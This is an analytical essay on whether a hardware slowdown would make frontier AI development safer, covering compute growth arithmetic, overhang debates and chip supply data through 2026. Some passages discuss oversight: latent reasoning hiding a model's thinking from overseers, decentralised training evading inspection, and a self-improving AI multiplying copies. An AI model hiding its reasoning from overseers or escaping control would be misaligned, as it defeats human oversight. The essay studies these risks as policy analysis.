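# Would a hardware slowdown make frontier AI development safer or riskier?

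## What a hardware slowdown is, and why it could cut either way

A hardware slowdown is a marked fall in the growth rate of the computing power available to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a statistics page from the research group Epoch AI. Growth at that rate has to end at some point, if only because it would require more money and electricity than the world has. Some people who worry about dangerous AI expect a slowdown to make progress slower and oversight easier, while others expect developers to replace the missing chips with methods that are harder to monitor.

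### Compute and its three uses

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that an AI developer has available or uses. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that period, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it does perhaps a third of that. One chip would have needed roughly a thousand years to reach even the low end of the estimate, so developers link tens of thousands of chips in large data centres.

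Developers use compute for three things. *Training compute* goes into making a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. *Experiment compute* goes into research trials, such as small runs that test an idea before developers try it in a large one. *Inference compute* runs the finished model whenever somebody uses it.

The big training run accounts for a minority of an AI developer's compute spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and roughly $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of the R&D amount to the final runs that produced released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of money, and the final runs' share of the actual arithmetic is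 probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Research still dominates at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers.

The split matters because a developer can move chips from one use to another. In a 2025 analysis of how slowly large data centres get built, Epoch AI noted that a company could keep growing its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in its total compute had slowed, by giving training a larger share. The shortage would then first affect experiments or customers, and an observer who tracked only the size of training runs would miss it.

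Developers now also use inference to make models better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes *inference-time scaling*, which means letting a finished model compute for longer and work through intermediate steps before it answers. The gains have been largest on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### Three forms of slowdown

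*Chip stagnation* is a slowdown in which performance per chip or per dollar stops improving. A brief one occurred recently. In Epoch AI's figures, which start in 2023, performance per dollar stayed nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Physical limits could cause a lasting slowdown. *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in less than a decade, because heat makes very small transistors switch at random and light cannot etch details much finer than its own wavelength. It also listed ways around these limits, including stacking transistors in layers and designing chips only for AI.

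In a *supply shortage*, chips may keep improving, but the industry does not produce enough chips, memory or data centres. Memory is currently in short supply. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls it perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production as of late 2025. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, does not expect supply to catch up with demand before late 2028.

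An *imposed limit* is a slowdown that governments cause deliberately through a law, treaty or export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times.

Each kind of slowdown would probably affect safety differently. Chip stagnation would reach every developer at about the same time, and no official could lift it. A company could still increase its compute by buying more chips of the same kind, which would favour the richest companies. A given amount of compute would also require bigger buildings and more electricity than if chips had kept improving, and those are hard to hide.

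While a chip shortage lasts, chips go to whoever holds the best contracts. The shortage ends, possibly all at once, when new factories open. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that overcapacity could follow the present memory shortage. AI developers would then suddenly have plenty of memory.

An imposed limit can apply to some countries and not others, a new government can repeal it, and smugglers can get around it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. Enforcing a limit is also risky. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whether slowing down reduces risk depends on the mechanism, because whoever controlled the world's compute supply would necessarily hold great power.

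### The arithmetic of growth

Constantin writes the compute of a training run as a product: the time it takes, the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed that the chips achieve in practice. The last factor has changed little. The number of chips equals the money spent on chips divided by the price of one, so speed and price combine into performance per dollar, and the yearly growth rates multiply:

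> growth in training compute = growth in performance per dollar × growth in spending × growth in length of training runs

"Spending" has to mean spending on the chips themselves. The bill for a training run rises with each month the run lasts, so using the bill would count the run's length twice.

The following round numbers are illustrative but close to Epoch AI's recent estimates. If performance per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, spending on chips 2.5 times, and run length 1.4 times, training compute grows 5.25 times a year. That is about the rate of recent years, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If performance per dollar stops improving and nothing else changes, growth falls to 3.5 times a year and the tenfold increase takes 22 months. The effect is smaller than the phrase "the end of Moore's law" might suggest because increased spending has contributed more to this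 growth than better chips have, as Epoch AI also found for the whole period since 2010.

The other two factors have limits too. Investors may hesitate as the sums grow. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for a year finishes with year-old methods on year-old chips. Epoch AI estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier developers would reach that length around 2027.

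The formula does not show how its factors can affect each other, though. The nine-month estimate assumes that chips keep improving at their historical pace. If they stopped improving, a developer would lose less by using old chips for longer, so longer training runs would presumably make sense. A shortage can affect two factors at once, because scarce chips cost more and some buyers cannot get them at any price. A legal cap on the size of training runs would limit the product directly, regardless of the individual factors.

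### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips, through better methods or better data. Researchers measure this *algorithmic progress* by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates vary widely, but most imply that it falls severalfold. To measure the combined effect of chips and methods, researchers use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

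Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, it has four times as much training compute, and better methods let it reach any given capability with a third of the compute previously needed. The algorithmic gain is 3, so effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. The new model should perform about as well as one trained on 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

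If a slowdown halved the growth rate of training compute, fourfold growth would become twofold growth, because growth compounds. The consequences would depend heavily on what happens to the methods.

| Illustrative case | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic gain, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow 144-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 2 |
| Compute slows, methods do not | ×2 | ×3 | ×6 | 2.8 |
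| Compute and methods both slow | ×2 | ×1.7 | ×3.5 | 4 |
| Compute stands still, methods do not | ×1 | ×3 | ×3 | 4.5 |

In this example, the slowdown causes a delay of about ten months if research continues unaffected, and two years if research slows in proportion. Much of the disagreement about hardware slowdowns is about which case is more realistic.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of everything else. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a *software intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds a good chance that a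 lack of compute would not stop such a loop.

Effective compute is also a crude measure, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on it, calls it a simplification. One problem is that some methods are *scale-dependent innovations*, meaning that their efficiency gain grows with the compute they run on. A technique might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small run and a factor of twenty in a large one. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from using a handful of such methods at ever larger scale. If so, part of that progress would stop if a hardware slowdown kept compute from growing.

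### The case that a slowdown is safer

A hardware slowdown could make frontier AI development safer by giving researchers longer to test models and find ways to control them, and governments longer to write rules. The extra time would help with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Scarce compute would also limit frontier development to the few companies that could afford the chips, and those companies would need very large data centres, which inspectors can find. Regulators could keep using *compute thresholds*, quantities of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model, because a dangerous model would still need a training run large enough to stand out.

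### The case that a slowdown is riskier

The opposing argument is that developers short of chips would look for other ways to make progress. Constantin wrote that AI progress after the end of scaling might even accelerate, driven by "less predictable factors" than steadily improving hardware. Some of the substitutes could be harder to inspect. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before answering, and overseers can read this *visible reasoning*, also called chain of thought. A developer looking for efficiency might turn to *latent reasoning*, which stays inside the model's numerical states and never appears as words. Developers might also rely more on long inference, which would make a model's abilities depend on how long somebody ran it after the safety tests. Or they might adopt *decentralised training*, in which machines at many sites train one model over ordinary network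 links, leaving no single large building for an inspector to visit. Once the hardware constraint ended, an *overhang* of unused chips or methods could let capabilities jump.

### What "safer" means

These arguments appeal to different goods, and a slowdown could improve one while damaging another. Four measures keep them apart.

One is how many months or years a hardware slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. This measure doesn't include whether anyone uses the delay well.

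Another is how visible models are to overseers, such as a company's own safety staff, outside testers and governments. They need to know that a model exists and where its developer trained it, and they need some way to see how it reaches its answers. A slowdown could make it easier to find out where a model was trained but harder to see how it reasons.

The number of organisations able to reach the frontier matters because each one has to behave well. According to Epoch AI, five companies made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Fewer companies would be easier to supervise, but they would also hold more power, which is the worry about imposed limits. Slower hardware would not necessarily keep the number down, because companies with far fewer chips can catch up if the leaders stall while efficient methods spread.

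The last measure is the speed of change, meaning how much more capable models become in a month or a year, which determines how long society has to react to each step. A limit that held AI back for two years and was followed by three years' worth of progress in six months would do well on time before dangerous capabilities but very badly on speed.

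## Arguments about overhang: does slower growth now mean a jump later?

Some people worry that held-back AI progress will return later as a jump. In 2014 this was an argument against faster chips, and in 2023 OpenAI used it to argue for building powerful AI sooner. Both arguments are about spare computing power, and neither counts against a slowdown in chip progress. The case against a hardware slowdown needs a separate argument about unused methods.

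### From Bostrom to OpenAI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was interested in "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes its speed as a fraction:

> rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

When somebody first writes human-level AI software, the world may already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, because anyone with a working system can improve its output just by running more copies on faster machines.

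He argues that rapid chip progress makes such an overhang more likely. When computers improve quickly, programmers spend fewer hours exploring what is possible at each level of performance, so they tend to find the winning design only after hardware is well past the minimum it needs. The takeoff that follows is faster and leaves people less time to react. It is also harder to contain, since a few processors would be enough for a dangerous system, and small projects could compete with large ones that might be more careful.

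Bostrom also objects to faster hardware progress for two reasons that do not depend on an overhang. It brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. It also lets people reach machine intelligence by brute-force search, without understanding what they have built. He sees one possible benefit, that a fast takeoff might leave a single power in charge and so prevent later conflicts. He tentatively concludes that faster hardware progress is undesirable unless other threats to humanity's survival turn out to be extremely large.

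All of this favours slower chips. Bostrom describes a scenario close to chip stagnation, in which a large project builds the first human-level machine on expensive supercomputers after the historical improvement in chips has ended. Nobody could then scale it up cheaply, so the takeoff might be slow, though he thought a faster takeoff was more likely.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists a related objection she had heard to slowing AI down. It holds that the faster people work on AI now, the smoother progress will be, and that smoothness matters more than how long development takes. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), gives a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He writes that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, and a slow takeoff. He suggests that an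 early arrival makes coordination easier and is more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

The reasoning is that chips get better and more numerous every year whatever AI researchers do, so an AGI built early has fewer spare chips to spread onto. Altman takes the growth of chips as given and asks when AI should arrive, while Bostrom asks how fast chips should improve. They agree that a small stock of spare chips is safer, and a hardware slowdown would help keep it small. In the same text, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, but it did not explain how to keep this imposed limit from creating the overhang that Altman feared.

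### Stored-up chips and stored-up methods

Unused chips pile up if AI research pauses while chips improve, but methods might pile up instead if chips stall while research continues. Bostrom called the second case an algorithm overhang and thought it possible but perhaps less likely. People often treat the two cases as the same, although the numbers for them are quite different.

At the invented rates used earlier, training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. This example considers a two-year interruption to that growth.

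If all AI research and training stopped for two years while the chip industry carried on as before, there would be 16 times as much compute at the end, but the methods would be two years old. Developers could apply those methods to the new chips almost at once, gaining about 13 months of ordinary progress. With normal growth on top, effective compute would rise 192-fold in the first year after the pause. It would still end that year at one-ninth of what it would have been without a pause, because nobody improved the methods during those two years.

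Suppose instead that compute stands still and research continues. New methods that work on existing chips go straight into use, so unused methods don't accumulate. Effective compute rises ninefold during the stall, and when chip growth resumes at its old rate, effective compute returns to twelvefold growth without a jump.

Methods accumulate unused only if developers cannot exploit them on existing chips, as with scale-dependent innovations. Suppose each year's threefold gain combines a 1.5-fold gain that works immediately with a twofold gain that appears only on larger clusters. A two-year stall would then store up a fourfold gain. If the first year of new chips released all of it, growth that year would be 48-fold.

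| Illustrative case | Growth during the two years | Growth in the year after | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | ×144 | ×12 | ×1,728 |
| Research stops, chips improve | ×1 | ×192 | ×192 |
| Chips stall, new methods all work on old chips | ×9 | ×12 | ×108 |
| Chips stall, some methods need bigger clusters | ×2.25 | ×48 | ×108 |
| The same, but the missing chips all arrive at once | ×2.25 | ×768 | ×1,728 |

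The last row applies only if the missing chips have already been made, because chips that factories never produced cannot all arrive at once. It fits a case where a government caps the size of training runs while chip production and research continue. Chips and better methods would then accumulate together, and lifting the cap would let developers use both at once.

The two rows above it probably overstate the overhang a stall would leave, since they assume that researchers keep inventing at full speed on a fixed stock of chips. If progress in methods depends on experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, researchers would develop hardly any new methods during a complete stall to use later. They would also struggle to discover that a method works best at large scale without a large cluster to try it on.

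### When a restriction leads to a jump

In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a limit on training compute would cause rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The limit has to end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and progress has to be able to catch up to roughly where it would have been without it.

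He describes two extreme models of catching up after a pause. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and developers return to it afterwards. In the other, the pause delays everything by its full length. He expected the truth to lie between them but did not know where. One way to estimate this is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, chips matter most and catching up is easy.

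He thinks full catch-up is unlikely, partly because a developer would do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investment, staff and user data, and they speed up research directly. A developer held back for two years would have missed two years of these benefits.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that developers barred from larger training runs would make faster progress on algorithms. He guessed that staff who scale up training cannot easily switch to inventing methods, that a lack of money was not limiting research, and that a company able to find better methods sooner would already have done so. If these guesses from 2023 are right, methods would improve no faster than before, which weakens the argument that scarcity pushes developers towards efficiency.

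The three forms of slowdown meet these conditions to very different degrees. Chip stagnation would probably end slowly. Even after engineers found a way past the physical limits, manufacturers would have to refit their factories, and Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years. Progress might well catch up, but it would take years.

A supply shortage meets the catch-up condition better, because research, revenue and demand all continue while it lasts. But a sudden end to the shortage is doubtful, because very large data centres take years to build. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work started. Builders also tend to finish such sites in phases, which adds capacity gradually. The glut of memory that Howell fears would arrive faster, but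 memory is of little use without chips and buildings.

An imposed limit can end suddenly. According to Stein-Perlman, the rule could expire, a court could strike it down, a government could change its mind, or a rival country's success could cause a panic like the one after Sputnik. Whether progress then jumps depends on what the rule restricted. A cap on training runs leaves chips in data centres that developers can use for a larger run once the cap ends. A limit on chip production leaves no such spare chips, and Stein-Perlman says that overhang does not apply to measures that raise the cost of compute. Export controls fall in between. If the United States lifted its controls, Chinese developers could bid for chips that now go elsewhere, so they might advance quickly even though the world's total supply of chips had not changed.

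He advised governments to consider how a ceiling would end before imposing it, and preferably to raise it gradually or to rely on safety audits of large training runs. That seems right, because a gradual rise removes the first condition whether or not the second holds.

### What happened with other technologies

If held-back technologies usually rebound, there should be historical examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for such examples and summarized his answer as "No".

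He took several hundred graphs from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and AI Impacts' own study of sudden progress. The database has 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and the study added 21 case histories. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. To count as overhang, the pause also had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the rebound had to come from an input that had kept improving during the pause. He separately considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

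The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend line before stalling again. Heninger adds that few people put serious money into the record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier and made progress more gradual.

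Heninger could not draw a conclusion from the end of alcohol prohibition in the United States because he could not find comparable production costs from before and after. Progress in optical fibre paused and then returned to its old trend, but the pause happened because one generation of the technology needed three simultaneous changes before it worked. Heninger set this case aside because no policy had caused the pause. It is a better precedent for chip stagnation, since chipmakers stuck at a physical limit would also be waiting for several pieces to come together.

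He offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked, and the people are slow to return. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly. This matters for AI, which is one of the main markets for advanced chips. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a temporary ban than leap ahead.

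Heninger's first two explanations are about bans and do not carry over to chip stagnation or a shortage. Investors do not abandon an industry because it can't get enough chips to meet demand. He also doesn't report how many of the graphs contained an external pause, so it is hard to know how often an overhang could have appeared. In the forum discussion of the survey, a commenter proposed the naval treaty of 1922 as a possible case of overhang, because it held back battleships until the late 1930s and preceded an enormous American building programme. Heninger found something like overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. He came to consider the tonnage data behind this finding worthless, and the war explains the American shipbuilding well enough without overhang.

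The best reply is probably from a reader of the AI Impacts blog, who argued that most technologies in the survey were limited by research on the technology itself, so a pause in that research left nothing to catch up with. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses. The land speed record supports this, because it was limited by the engine and was the one case that came close to a later jump. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar case that involved no pause. The World Wide Web spread so quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

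But the reply works only for a pause in research. It depends on compute continuing to accumulate as before, which doesn't happen in a hardware slowdown.

### Objections to the whole worry

The August 2023 forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* divides the case against pausing into two claims. The first is that most progress on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that researchers end up with less useful time than if nobody had paused. The post disputes only the second claim.

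The post mainly argues that a pause would depress nearly everything that drives progress. Companies would invest less in chip factories, research and software tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these things have to happen in sequence, so working through the backlog could take nearly as long as the original progress would have. The researchers the post responds to seem to expect most alignment progress to come in a short window before superhuman AI, perhaps a couple of years long. On that view, a rebound would have to finish within months, or a year at most, to shorten that window much. The post suggests, based on the 2023 chip shortage, that a rebound would take longer.

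The author concedes, though, that they would be "much less surprised to see a sharp spike" after a slowdown that held back only one input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at full speed. So this objection, though quite strong against fears about a general pause, is less reassuring about a hardware slowdown. Reassurance there has to come from chip supply returning slowly. The objection also doesn't apply to a pause on only the largest training runs, since smaller-scale research and chip production could both continue.

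Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI is so dangerous that hurrying towards it to avoid an overhang would be suicidal. In an online supplement, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's chips might still be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there would be a thousand such systems. They point out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient.

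The best answer is that new chip designs still need factories, so fast progress would have to come from better algorithms, in a software intelligence explosion. Whether that could happen on a fixed stock of chips is a separate dispute. If it could, using up the spare chips early would not protect anyone, though a smaller stock would at least mean fewer copies of the AI.

When a training run finishes, its chips can be used to run the trained model. A reader commented on the AI Impacts post that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies at once. Racing doesn't remove this kind of overhang, because every large training run creates it. A hardware slowdown would shrink the cluster, though better methods would also let each copy run on less hardware.

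Yudkowsky and Soares regard Altman's argument as an excuse, since he went on to seek far more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* makes the same complaint, with a later note that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Altman's conduct has no bearing on whether his argument was sound. One commenter defended the chip-building, arguing that chips which go straight into AI clusters are not idle, so developers learn from each increase and no reserve accumulates. Another replied that if the danger is a world full of chips, the way to avoid it is to make fewer. The defence holds only while frontier models need all the chips, because a method that needed far fewer would leave the rest spare.

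Their deeper objection is that exposing the world to ever smarter AI as fast as possible does not teach anyone how to make it safe. Altman took the opposing view, writing that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In the numerical example, stopping research for two years while chips improve delays dangerous capabilities by only about 11 months, because the rebound takes back about 13 of the 24 months. Safety researchers get two years with the old models but lose 13 months with the intermediate ones. If they would learn much more from intermediate models than from old ones, the loss outweighs the gain. If chips instead stall for two years and then improve again at their usual rate, and new methods go into use as they appear, the delay is about 13 months and researchers lose no time with the intermediate models.

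## Industry data on chips: is a slowdown coming, and of what form?

AI chips will probably keep improving until at least 2029, although smaller transistors now account for less of the improvement. Even so, frontier developers' compute is likely to grow more slowly by around the end of the decade, because factories already cannot meet demand and spending cannot keep rising at its recent rate for long.

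### Where the gains come from

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. Gains like this come from several kinds of improvement, some of which have much more room left than others.

Chips have traditionally improved through smaller transistors. A manufacturer can fit more of them on the same area of silicon, and each one uses less power. Transistors can keep shrinking for some years, but each generation improves chips less than earlier ones did.

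Designers can also join several pieces of silicon in one package. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, an area called a reticle, which limits the size of each piece, or die. Nvidia's Blackwell package contains two dies. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about the limits of AI scaling, puts the package's speed at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, against 10¹⁵ for the single-die H100. That is only 25% more per die, so smaller transistors explain little of Blackwell's jump in performance per dollar. Packages can keep growing for a while, but manufacturers still have to make every die in them, so most of the saving comes from moving data over shorter distances.

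Speed gains from lower precision are closer to running out. A chip does more operations per second when it uses shorter numbers, and chipmakers have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Each halving roughly doubles the speed, and only two halvings remain below four bits. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit formats, even for training. The 49% figure mostly excludes this gain, because Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it uses.

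Faster memory and faster links between chips raise a chip's speed in practice, because processors often sit idle waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only arithmetic operations therefore understates how quickly the capacity to run such models is growing.

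Buyers would also gain if Nvidia's profit margins shrank. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to manufacturing cost. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected lower margins to cut the cost of data centres with Nvidia chips by 30% to 60%. This saving could happen only once. But another participant warned against treating such one-off gains as a separate category, because much of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, may also have consisted of them.

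### What manufacturers have promised

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It names each generation of its manufacturing process, such as N2 for the "2-nanometre" process, though these names no longer describe the size of any part of the chip. TSMC published its plans up to 2029 in April 2026 (TSMC, 2026), and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the gains the company promised.

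| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 7–10% higher | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 2–3% higher | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | about 20% higher | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | about 6% higher | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

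TSMC designed its A16 and A12 manufacturing processes for AI and other heavy computing. Both supply power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for wiring on the front.

These gains are modest. If a chip is limited by its power supply, using 25% to 30% less power per operation lets it do 33% to 43% more operations with the same electricity. Over the roughly two and a half years between N2 and A14, that is 12% to 15% a year, far below the recent 49%. The gain per dollar will be smaller than this gain per watt if the newer silicon costs more to make.

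A reader of the Tom's Hardware article compared A14's 20% gain in density with the step from 45 to 32 nanometres, which more than doubled density. Another reader objected that manufacturers now take smaller steps more often, which is true, but annual growth is still slower. Even if A14 arrived only two years after N2, density would have grown less than 10% a year, compared with about 45% a year for the older step.

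TSMC's plans for packaging are more ambitious. It now makes packages with 5.5 reticles' worth of silicon. It plans to make a 14-reticle package in 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For 2029 it plans a 40-reticle system built on a wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers print chips. It also expects to start producing optical links inside the package in 2026, which it says use half the power of links on the circuit board and cut the delay tenfold.

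In March 2025, Nvidia presented a plan to follow Blackwell with Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Rubin uses HBM4, a new generation of high-bandwidth memory with twice as many data connections to each stack as the previous one. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin.

Recent plans for new chip processes have mostly held up, with delays of about a year. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Its A16 process has slipped from 2026 to 2027, a delay TSMC attributes to its customers' schedules. Much longer delays are possible. Intel planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but did not sell chips made with it in volume until 2019. TSMC and Samsung kept advancing during that time, so the industry did not stall.

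TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a chipmaking process like A14 now takes five to seven years to develop, build factories for and bring to high-volume production. Test chips made with A14 already reach close to 90% of their target performance. Chips would therefore stagnate before 2030 only if well-advanced work failed. There would also be some warning, because a process for the early 2030s should already be in development.

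### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The lower rate looks more like a return to normal after the post-ChatGPT boom than the start of a decline, since by Epoch's count the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Epoch found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant, and buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips could explain it. By contrast, the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

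The 2.5-fold rate is about what rising spending and better chips would produce together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at about 70% a year, or 1.7-fold. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5. Sales would grow about 1.5-fold a year if only the chip improvements continued, and 1.7-fold if only the spending growth continued. Even if both stopped, the world's total stock of chips would keep growing, because companies would still add new chips each year.

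The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This estimate is based on ten record-holding data centres, and when Epoch varied the data to reflect uncertainty in them, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 opened, to about 760,000 in May 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July.

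Epoch then expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. It projected that a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch described this as a return to trend, but the record would grow only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. That rate understates growth because Colossus 2 was somewhat above the trend line, but Hyperion would still be about 30% below it. Delays are also more likely than early openings.

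Training runs could keep growing even if the record size for a single site stops rising. Companies can use a large site for several jobs at once, and they can link sites together, though few link them yet.

### Shortages

*TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 TSMC's Wei called demand "insane" and said that supply restrictions were everywhere. TSMC also could not get enough chipmaking equipment, because the equipment makers were short of components. A month later its finance chief told investors that the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. The equipment problem may have eased, or TSMC may have been more reassuring when speaking to investors.

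TSMC's customers can't easily switch to another chipmaker. Rißka writes in *Chipfertiger können Nachfrage für AI auf Jahre nicht stillen* that TSMC expects to fall short of demand for years, while Samsung missed its chance to expand and Intel postponed its expansion. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* that Wei promised shareholders stable prices. If TSMC doesn't raise prices to match demand, it has to ration wafers some other way, which favours large customers with long-standing orders.

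Packaging is also in short supply. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call describes capacity as very tight for both wafers and advanced packaging. Memory is scarce too, and that shortage may last until late 2028 or beyond.

TSMC has responded by raising its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and promising to spend even more over the next three years. It is adding three factories for its 3-nanometre process and building 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, and it has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Meanwhile, its output is growing quickly. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that in July the company expected revenue to grow slightly more than 40% in 2026, and that by October the figure was 44%.

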